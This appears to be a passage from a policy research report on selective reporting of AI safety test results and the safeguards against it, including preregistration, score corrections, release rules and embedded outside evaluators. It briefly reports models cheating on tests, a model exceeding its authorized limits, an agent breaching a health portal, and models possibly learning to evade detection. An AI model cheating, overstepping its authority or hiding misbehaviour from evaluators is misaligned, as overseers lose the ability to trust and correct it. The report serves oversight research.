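Even a reader with access to the record would have to judge which runs to count. Suppose a log contains 40 runs of a hacking test. In 15 of them the software crashed, 10 were short trials to check the prompts, 10 used earlier versions of the model, and five were complete runs on the final version. If the developer reports the lowest score from the last five, describing it as the lowest of 40 would overstate how much selection took place. But describing it as the lowest of five would understate the selection if the developer had used the short trials to find the prompts that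 gave the lowest scores.

In medicine and psychology, researchers can sometimes detect selective reporting without seeing any unpublished results. They collect hundreds of studies and check whether improbably many barely reach statistical significance. There are too few AI safety reports to do this, and their tests, thresholds and methods differ too much between models.

METR describes a similar difficulty in interpreting favourable results about a model's behaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's cheating, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less in tests, they may have improved, or they may have learned to avoid detection. An outsider could not tell which from a report showing little misbehaviour, and METR thinks finding out would require deep access to a company's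 internal systems.

### Accounts from inside OpenAI

People inside a company can compare what a team knew with what it told those in charge. Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a few days before he returned. In May 2024, she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the board could not really know how well those processes were working or what needed to change.

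Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited an outside law firm's review, which had concluded that the old board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion is about the board's motives and does not directly address whether the information was inaccurate.

Toner's account is rare public testimony that an AI company's board received inaccurate information about safety. But it is one participant's account of a bitter dispute, and she was describing the company's procedures and gave no example of a withheld test score. Inaccurate information also differs from selective reporting. If she is right, though, the board would have had difficulty noticing selective reporting too, because it did not know how the safety processes worked.

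More recently, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI has since confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it held the model back.

An unfavourable result reached the people who make the decision, and they acted on it even though this hurt the company somewhat, so the team does not always filter out bad news. But the circumstances made candour easier than usual. Incidents involving OpenAI's agents were already public, and Australia said in September that one of the agents had breached a government health portal. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been risky for the business as well as for the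 public. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what a team would report about a borderline result when nobody outside was watching for that fault.

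## Safeguards that have been tested

Outsiders can rarely detect selective reporting in a finished report, so most safeguards either limit the developer's choices before it sees any results or reveal the range of results it could have reported. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards, though mainly on research studies and leaderboards, not on release decisions.

### Fixing the test in advance

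Preregistration means recording a test and its analysis before seeing any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for preregistering tests of AI models. The researcher enters the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the randomness settings, the limits on length and retries, the main outcome and the statistical test. If an AI judge will mark the answers, the researcher also enters its version and instructions, along with a rule for refused or unreadable answers.

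The template also has a section on earlier trials, where the researcher reports how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. As Vaccaro points out, trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong. But the researcher may have picked that prompt because it gave the expected result, so readers need to know about the other fourteen.

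Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

The simulation measures how much selection is possible, but not how much of it the template prevents. In psychology, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selection, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

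A developer can get around preregistration by testing its model first. It can run an automated test in an afternoon, keep the configuration it likes, register that configuration and run the test again. Unless the developer admits to the first run, the record will look proper.

### Registering before the model exists

One way to prevent selective reporting is to register the test before the release of the model it will be run on. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, developed this idea for researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, then registers it along with a list of the kinds of future model that qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it and reports the result.

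Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions whose answers they already knew. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 reviews of scientific papers was written by a person or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed that people had written them all. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. No one had tried to change the diets of the people who kept the diaries, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

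They used 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released:

| Task | True value | What counted as a false finding | False findings | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by an AI | 0% | 3% or more | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Second day lower in calories | 50% | 53% or more | 44 | 32 (73%) |

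The researchers also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had given false findings on the model before it gave none on Grok 4.20.

Many of the false findings in the diary task were probably due to luck. With 100 pairs, a fair coin would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. In the published scores, 24% of usable results on this task reached it. A configuration that had reached it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so searching for a successful configuration gave the researcher almost no advantage. On the reviews, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, which suggests that some configurations gave similarly misleading results on several models. The protocol protects well against lucky results but less well against consistently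 misleading configurations.

A determined researcher could register the configuration that scored highest on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false findings under either strategy. It blocked at least half when the researchers analyzed each company's models separately, though some of these groups were very small. It also kept real effects about as well as repeating the test on the same model would have.

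A researcher could get around preregistration more effectively by registering many configurations and reporting only the successful one. If each has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, ten registrations give a 96% chance of at least one false finding. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicate entries and another makes every entry public after a delay. A public list would let readers see the nine registrations that the researcher didn't mention.

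The protocol must be adjusted somewhat for release decisions because the model is then being tested rather than used to label data. A developer can't postpone a test of its new model until the next one comes out. It could register the test before training ends, but it would already have earlier checkpoints to practise on. These are likely to resemble the finished model much more closely than one company's model resembles another's, so a configuration chosen on a checkpoint would probably carry over to the finished model more often than configurations did in the experiments.

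The original protocol works better for choosing a judge. A developer could promise to have the answers graded by the first qualifying model that another company releases after a certain date. The developer could not then compare several judges and choose the most lenient, but nobody would yet have studied the judge's errors.

### One frozen candidate on fresh tasks

Developers often have to try many versions of a system to find a good one. This doesn't inflate the final score if they choose the best version on one set of tasks, stop changing it, and test it once on another set. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a benchmark that measures how well AI agents write the tests programmers use to check code. The benchmark has 1,700 tasks for developing a system and 300 different ones for evaluating it.

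The researchers also built TestHelix, a system that revises its own strategy for writing tests. It proposes strategies using the development tasks, then checks one frozen candidate on a separate set of tasks before the final benchmark. With two models, it scored 8.67 and 9.00 percentage points higher than the models' usual software. The search never used the final tasks, so the strategy could not have been selected for a lucky score on them.

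A developer that follows this procedure can still choose what to compare the winner with. TestHelix gained 11.67 to 12.00 points over a baseline called Single, with matched limits on computing. Li and colleagues give the smaller gains in their abstract, but a company advertising a product might prefer the larger ones.

The developer could also break the rule by freezing a candidate, failing the final test, changing the candidate and reporting the next attempt as the only one. Each new attempt, even on fresh tasks, is another chance to pass by luck. Reusing the same tasks is worse, because the developer can learn from earlier mistakes on them. An honest developer must either have new tasks for each attempt or accept a failure as final.

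To prevent repeated attempts, someone other than the developer could hold the tasks. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam whose organizers would keep even the types of task secret until every developer had submitted its final model. They would run all the models through the same software and then release the tasks and code. Before the exam, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks so that anyone could later check that nobody had altered them. The rules would also fix the number of runs and how their results are combined.

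The quality of the tasks matters as much as their secrecy. Cruz and Aji describe a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on a set of school mathematics problems. After other researchers cleaned up the set, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. An exam with faulty questions would have shown the models as tied, and the developer or decision-maker would have had to judge which was better.

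Organizers can use a sealed exam only once, because its tasks become public, and they might not be able to publish a weapons test at all. If a company runs its model on its own computers, organizers have to trust that it submitted the version it promised.

### Correcting the winner's score

Fresh tasks are expensive, so a developer may want to use the same pool both to compare configurations and to estimate the benefit of tuning. SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes this possible by repeatedly dividing the pool. The developer first completes its search on other tasks and freezes a shortlist. It then follows these steps:

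1. Split the pool of questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every configuration on the shortlist on one half, and give higher-scoring configurations more weight.
3. Score the configurations on the other half, and take their average using those weights.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

Within a single split, no question affects both the weights and the scores. The method calculates uncertainty by randomly changing how much each question counts and measuring how far the estimate would move. This accounts for chance in both the final scores and the choice of weights.

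The weight of a configuration with score *s* is proportional to e^(*s*/τ), where τ controls how strongly the method favours the best one. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the winner. If two configurations almost tie, a change in one answer can then switch the winner and make the estimate jump. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value about 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner. With gradual weights, they did so between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time, however close the configurations were.

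This stability makes the result less useful to a developer that releases only the winning configuration and needs an estimate of how well that one will do. The main experiments used τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal. For example, three configurations scoring 60%, 55% and 50% would receive weights of 35%, 33% and 32%. The result therefore estimates how well the system would do if the developer picked a configuration from the shortlist almost at random.

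Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, with two tuning methods and four budgets. They compared each reported score with a reference value based on SIREN's own weights. SIREN's average error was never more than 0.2 points. The next table compares the winner's ordinary score with an estimate that repeatedly chooses a winner on one half and scores it on the other:

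| Subject and tuning method | Winner's ordinary score, above reference | Winner scored on the other half, above reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 points | 2.25 points | 0.81 points |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 points | 0.67 points | 0.76 points |
| Law, random search | 1.90 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 points | 0.08 points | 0.93 points |

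The last column shows roughly how much the winner's score is inflated by using the same questions to choose and score it. The estimate is rough because choosing on only half the questions also tends to produce a slightly worse winner. Much of the remaining gap on mathematics arises because the winner really is better than a near-average of the shortlist.

In one close case, on mathematics, the untuned model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6%. With a medium-sized tuning budget, the winner's ordinary score was 21.1% and SIREN's estimate was 19.4%. Repeatedly choosing a winner on one half and scoring it on the other gave 20.5%. Tuning therefore appears to help if the developer releases the winner, but not if it picks from the shortlist almost at random.

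A developer could also manipulate the shortlist. Suppose the three configurations above belong to a dangerous-capability test with a limit of 50%. SIREN with τ = 1 would give about 55%, and the model would fail. If the developer added three configurations that each scored 20%, the estimate would fall to about 41% and the model would pass. With τ = 0.01, the estimate would stay at about 60%, but the instability near ties would return. Someone therefore has to fix both τ and the shortlist criteria before the developer sees the scores.

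### How unusual is the reported result?

A decision-maker can compare a reported score with the scores that other reasonable methods would have given, instead of correcting it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measure this with an "m-value", the share of plausible analyses that would produce a claim at least as strong as the reported one. The m-value summarizes a specification curve as a single number for each claim.

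Suppose reviewers accept 200 configurations of a dangerous-capability test, and the developer reports a score of 38%. If six of them give 38% or less, the one-sided m-value is 6/200, or 3%. Miao and colleagues usually double the smaller tail, as in a two-sided statistical test, which would give 6% here. The one-sided version suits this case better because a developer seeking release benefits only from a low score.

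Finding the other analyses is the hard part. Miao and colleagues used AI agents to search for them in survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave 20 agents a pro-immigration belief, 20 an anti-immigration belief and 20 no stated belief. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds and recorded them all. After removing unusable results and analyses that an AI reviewer considered seriously flawed, the researchers had 4,392 left. The exercise cost about $100.

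They then compared this collection with 897 analyses by 42 human research teams. If the teams' results had been typical of the collection, about 5% would have had a two-sided m-value below 0.05, and about 1% would have had one below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Of the teams' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

This is evidence that the published analyses were unusual, but it doesn't prove that anyone selected them for their results. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and the human teams may have had good reasons for choosing those models. An honest evaluator who picks one configuration at random will also get a result in the most extreme 5% one time in 20.

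Ordinary review of a finished report is a weak safeguard against selective reporting. In a related experiment, Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions but told them all to analyze the data rigorously. The two sides reached different conclusions, and 137 of the 160 reports passed an AI review for serious errors. The sides' results barely differed in the first round of analysis. They diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further when it chose which result to report. A developer's team could bias its results in the same way without intending to mislead anyone.

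A cautious developer could also avoid a suspicious m-value. Suppose the model scores below its 50% limit under only 30 of the 200 configurations. Reporting the 20th-lowest score would give a one-sided m-value of 10%. A reader looking for values below 5% would not object, although the model fails under 85% of the configurations. The m-value measures only how unusual a reported result is, so the decision-maker still needs a rule for acting on the whole range of results.

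### Average, share or worst case

If a decision-maker has a score from every configuration on an agreed list, the release rule could depend on the average score, the share of configurations with a passing score, or the worst score. This choice can affect which models pass. The next table uses invented scores from five configurations of a dangerous-capability test. The average rule requires a mean below 50%, the share rule requires at least four of the five scores to be below 50%, and the worst-case rule requires all five to be.

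| Model | Five scores (%) | Average rule | Share rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41, 43, 44, 46, 48 | Pass (44.4) | Pass (5 of 5) | Pass (48) |
| B | 20, 24, 28, 33, 75 | Pass (36.0) | Pass (4 of 5) | Fail (75) |
| C | 15, 20, 52, 54, 56 | Pass (39.4) | Fail (2 of 5) | Fail (56) |
| D | 44, 45, 47, 48, 90 | Fail (54.8) | Pass (4 of 5) | Fail (90) |

Model B might score 75% when it has good tools and many attempts. An attacker can choose those conditions, so the worst-case rule is right for tests that measure help with an attack. The average makes more sense for a common fault such as rudeness, if the decision-maker weights each configuration by how often people use the model that way. The share rule limits the effect of one faulty test, but under it a score of 51% counts the same as 90%.

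Each rule gives the developer a different way to cheat. Under the average rule, the developer of model D could add five near-copies of the configuration that gave 44%, which would lower the mean to 49.4%. Under the share rule, the developer of model C would need ten extra configurations with passing scores. A decision-maker can prevent this by grouping similar configurations and counting each group once. Extra configurations cannot help under the worst-case rule, so the developer of model B would have to argue that the test with the 75% result was unfair.

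The worst-case rule also blocks more safe models by bad luck. In the earlier 200-prompt test, a model with a true failure rate of 3% has a 96% chance of passing one run. If it had to pass in ten configurations, each with its own prompts and the same true failure rate, its chance would fall to 66%. With 64 configurations, it would be about 7%. Using 2,000 prompts in each configuration would nearly eliminate this problem, but covering all 64 would take 128,000 answers.

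Li and colleagues used an all-or-nothing rule of this kind in TestPrism. Under the usual scoring, an agent's software tests must reject the original faulty program and accept one correct solution, and the best agent succeeded on 59.67% of tasks. When its tests also had to accept four other correct solutions and reject five incorrect ones, it succeeded on only 28%. The stricter rule revealed tests that accepted faulty programs or rejected correct ones, which checking against a single solution would have missed.

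### Making the developer rank its own entries

A developer can improve its chance of topping a leaderboard by entering several copies of the same model, because one may score high by luck. If ten companies have equally good models and each enters once, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters ten copies while the others still enter once, its chance rises to 10/19, or about 53%.

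In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much submitting extra copies of a model could raise its rank on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They simulated new votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as each model's true quality. On leaderboards with fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, one extra copy moved some models up by about eight places on average. It did little for models at the very top or bottom, where the scores are further apart.

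Their remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. The site still calculates scores from the votes, but no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model, and the votes give copy 1 a score of 1190 and copy 2 a score of 1215. Without the rule, the company can advertise 1215. With the rule, if the company ranked copy 1 first, both copies receive 1190. If it ranked copy 2 first, that copy keeps its 1215, but the company had to choose the order before knowing which copy would get lucky. The company's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so entering a second copy does not raise its best score on average.

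Under the rule, extra copies brought almost no benefit in the simulations. Some models still gained up to about two places, because adding a competitor slightly changes everyone else's score. The rule also made the overall ranking more accurate when developers ranked their models correctly, and usually even when they made some mistakes.

However, a developer can sometimes gain by ranking its own models falsely. Suppose it has a closed model with a true score of 1210 and an open-weight model with a true score of 1205. Neither can reach the top of the main leaderboard, but the open-weight model could lead the list of open-weight models, where its closest rival has 1208. If the votes give the closed model 1190 and the open-weight model 1215, an honest ranking caps the open-weight model at 1190, which puts it below the rival. If the developer had falsely ranked the open-weight model first, it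 would keep its 1215 and lead the list.

Hays and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this incentive. The site could apply the cap only when the votes leave real doubt about which of the two models is better. This prevents a false order from distorting the ranking once there are enough votes. Alternatively, the site could apply the cap separately within each leaderboard, so the closed model would not affect the open-weight list. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer entering one copy of each model then has no reason to lie about the order. But the same two models could appear in a different order on different lists, which might confuse readers.

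A more serious loophole appears if developers can add models over time. A developer could enter a copy, see its score, enter another copy ranked above it, and repeat this until one scored well by chance. The site would have to restrict when developers can rank new entries above old ones, which is difficult because a new model often is better. The analysis also leaves out private testing, such as Meta's tests of 27 versions before Llama 4. A developer could use private scores to choose its ranking, although fresh votes after release would remove the effect of chance on those scores.

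A release committee could adapt the idea to tests of a single model. Before testing, the team would rank its configurations by how well it thought each one measured the danger. It could then report the result from a lower-ranked configuration, but could not claim a safer result than the first-ranked configuration gave. This is close to preregistering one main test, and has the same weakness if the team has already tried all the configurations before ranking them.

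### Delay, obsolete tests and disputed configurations

For the models in their study, Thomas and colleagues calculated a median wait of about ten days for a new model and a mean of 14.5 days, with longer gaps around the winter holidays. A company registering a test of its own unreleased model would not have to wait for another release, but it would have to write the test earlier, when it knew less about what the model could do.

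New models can also make a registered test unusable. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the next model tested, gave too few readable answers to count in any of the 11 configurations on either task. Thomas and colleagues had a rule for this and moved on to the one after it. A release committee cannot skip a model that is awaiting its approval. If the software marks unreadable answers as wrong, a dangerous model may appear harmless.

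The developer needs some freedom to repair a test, but each repair gives it another chance to choose which result to report. Cruz and Aji propose that organizers disclose any scoring error they find, correct it and rerun every submission. Inside a company, the team could report the results from before and after a repair and explain the change. A decision-maker could then see when a repair had turned a failing score into a passing one. This works only if the team records the original result, and it might avoid doing so by calling the first run a trial.

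Disputes about which configurations are defensible may be harder to settle. Miao and colleagues asked three people with doctoral-level training in statistics to review each of 40 analyses for serious errors. A majority approved 31 of them, but reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement score was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40.

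This kind of disagreement matters most under a worst-case rule, where removing one configuration can reverse the decision. If model B's developer can find two reviewers who consider the 75% test unfair, the model passes. A committee can make this harder by choosing the reviewers itself and having them approve the list of tests before anyone runs them. But a fixed list could leave out a strong attack method that someone discovers a week later, so the committee would have to let people add harsher tests after the results are in, while requiring much stronger reasons to remove one.

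## Outside evaluators, company rules and laws

A list of tests fixed in advance, or a rule for combining scores, protects the decision-maker only if the developer can't secretly depart from it. Someone else has to choose the tests, or at least be able to see all the results. How well such an arrangement works depends on who picks the evaluation configuration, who can see the unreported runs, who pays the evaluator, and what happens to the developer if its report is misleading.

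### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports worked mainly from documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the wording of its questions and their lack of detail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public evidence that includes five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can use such material to find weaknesses in an argument but won't necessarily learn about a test run that the developer left out.

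Anthropic could also veto publication of a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or redact any part of it. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They disclosed these terms, which matters because a company with a veto can let only favourable reviews through, so readers need to know whether it blocked any others.

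The terms changed after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on this basis. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

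Anthropic's experts still choose the tests for the company's Risk Reports, but METR can publish its own assessment of the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A team with the same tools as the company's risk assessors should have a good chance of finding evaluations that a report omits. If it found a report misleading, its main sanction would be to say so in public.

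Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than METR. It is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, one of the areas where a selective report could do the most harm.

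### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and records |
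| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models and relevant results, and no public findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

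Of the four assessors, Transluce has the task most relevant to strategic selection, because it looks at coverage and can ask which tests OpenAI did not run. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, which would include information on how evaluation results affect release decisions. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four currently has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

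Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.

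The rule on conversations with employees could make selective reporting harder to expose. If an employee told Apollo that a team had run a test for deception ten times and reported only the best result, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

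Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to explain such limits publicly is an essential part of the agreement. This right lets readers know when to treat silence as bad news, as a public list of tests does in the economic models.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them, according to one of the principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use. But a finding that a report left out bad results would be much less useful if disclosed after the model's release.

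### Sampling the record

An assessor can detect missing results far more reliably by choosing what to inspect than by reading what the developer selects. Suppose a developer has records of 200 test runs and leaves ten unfavourable ones out of its report. An assessor who reads 20 of the 200 runs at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Reading 50 raises the chance to 95%. If the developer picks the runs, the chance may be zero no matter how many the assessor reads.

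METR's agreement with OpenAI includes sampling from the records of the chosen training run, which meets this condition within a narrow area. Apollo and Transluce will receive "relevant" results, so much depends on whether they can ask for the complete list from which OpenAI chose those results.

Outside evaluators also have limited time. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident in July. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If an agent recognized an omitted result only half the time, reading 50 random runs would give it a 74% chance of finding at least one of the ten, instead of 95%. The new assessments last longer (four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce's first one), but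 they also cover more.

### When the evaluator disagrees

An outside evaluator can expose a doubtful judgement without changing the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that it had not crossed a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that the company could not be confident of that after METR's report. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though one with fairly similar abilities, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Readers could still compare them, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published only its own finding.

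In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators who can "look and warn, but not stop" do not amount to control. They propose that a developer record each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would name the person who decided, the people who supplied the evidence, and anyone who challenged it. It would also cover earlier choices that shape a release, including which evaluations the developer ran. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary.

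Such a record would show a decision-maker that someone had objected to leaving out a result. It would not help if the team never recorded the result or nobody dared to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release. They support this proposal by comparing it with fifty older mechanisms, such as the cord that lets workers stop a Toyota production line, but it remains untested on AI developers.

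Anthropic already sends internal criticism of a Risk Report to its board, but only along with the decision. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. All three have criticized the new terms for assessors. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. These accounts come from people in a dispute with their former employer. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other OpenAI employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor about a missing result.

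### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. If a company could hire several evaluators and publish only one report, it would gain the same advantage as if it secretly repeated a test. In the earlier 200-prompt example, the unsafe model would have a 71% chance of at least one favourable report from three honest evaluators, each using their own prompts, compared with 34% from one evaluator. An agreement to publish every report would prevent the company from withholding the unfavourable ones.

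It would not stop the company from hiring an evaluator whose methods the company already knows to be lenient. For instance, the company could choose one that might be entirely sincere but counts partly unsafe answers as safe and leaves out unreadable ones.

Outside evaluation of AI models is often compared to credit rating. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, and it can often approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics blamed this arrangement for some of the inflated ratings on mortgage securities. An agency could win business from competitors by using a slightly more generous method, without having to lie.

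A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fees from AI developers has less to lose from a harsh report than a rating agency does. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that charges them could depend heavily on each one. With four equal clients, it would lose 25% of its income if one left, compared with 2% if it had fifty. Even an unpaid evaluator needs access to unreleased models, and a developer can decline to renew that access.

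Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Such rules cover the most obvious conflicts, but past relationships can be harder to judge. In earlier years, companies gave METR access and computing credits for its research, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on several research projects before the current assessment. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, according to the report, which suggests that it values its independence.

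Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulation to study questions such as when an evaluator's independence affects the market. It contains six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers, who interact over 40 monthly rounds. In one mode, language models play the organizations and explain their decisions. In the other, decisions follow simple rules, which allows many more runs.

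The simulation assumes that developers report selectively, so each developer's published score is the highest it has received so far. Even if the evaluator is not corrupt, a developer whose model never improved would end the 40 rounds with a score about 2.2 standard errors too high on average, assuming normally distributed errors.

In their main case study, Dave and colleagues examined whether the evaluator should publish its questions or keep them private. Keeping them private narrowed the gap between scores and consumers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. An honest evaluator can therefore mislead consumers by measuring the wrong things, and keeping its questions private does not always prevent this.

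The results are only weak evidence about capture, which occurs when an evaluator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. Dave and colleagues made so few runs with language models that they use those runs mainly to read the models' reasoning and to check the direction of effects. The basic set-up also has a single evaluator scoring every company, so a developer cannot look for a more lenient one. The researchers describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not claim that it predicts real behaviour.

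A more direct remedy would be for a third party to assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, so that a developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Dave and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by the AI Evaluator Forum for minimum conditions on access to models, payments that depend on the result, and recusal when an evaluator has a conflict of interest. Random assignment would be difficult because few organizations are qualified, and many of them have already worked for the developers they would have to assess.

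### Guidance on what to report

Published guidance calls for developers and outside evaluators to report most of the details needed to interpret a single result, but it is much weaker on unreported results.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the version of the model, its settings and prompts, the scoring method, and their relationship with the developer. It also advises them to say which users the test represents and whether those users make one attempt or hundreds. These disclosures would reveal many of the choices that can move a score across a threshold.

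ISED also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would have a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. But this interval does not account for selection. If a developer reports the highest of ten independent runs, an ordinary 95% interval will miss the true value about 22% of the time, nearly always because the reported score is too high. In the guidance, ISED does not ask evaluators to report every run, or even the number of runs. It does recommend "selective disclosure", but by this it means withholding details that could help an attacker or spoil a test.

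The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also has no rule on reporting all runs. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, divides information from biological tests into what developers should publish, what they should share with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The public part includes the study's limitations, an example question, the general level of risk before and after safeguards, and full results on public benchmarks.

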